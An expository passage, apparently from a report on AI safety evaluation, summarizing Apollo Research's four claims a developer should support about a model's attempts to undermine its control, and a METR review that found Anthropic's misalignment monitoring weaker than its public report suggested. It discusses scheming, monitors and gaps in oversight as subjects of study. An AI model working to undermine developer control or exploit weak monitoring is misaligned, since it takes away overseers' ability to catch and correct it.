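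Training records matter most for claims about what a model has an incentive to do. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support about attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control:

- Training did not reward such attempts.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to make them.
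- The model never made one while the developer used it internally.
- Monitors would detect reasoning that led to one.

Outsiders can check part of the second claim with ordinary access, but checking the first requires training records and checking the third requires logs of internal use. Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of behavior, therefore argues that evaluators should work inside the developer with deep, long-term access. Apollo would benefit from such arrangements, but it is right that no number of queries to a finished model can show what its training rewarded.

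How much an outside review can establish depends on what the developer shares. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. The reviewers, who work for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, read the internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

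Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They based their review solely on the report and describe the review as relatively lightweight. They also say that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.
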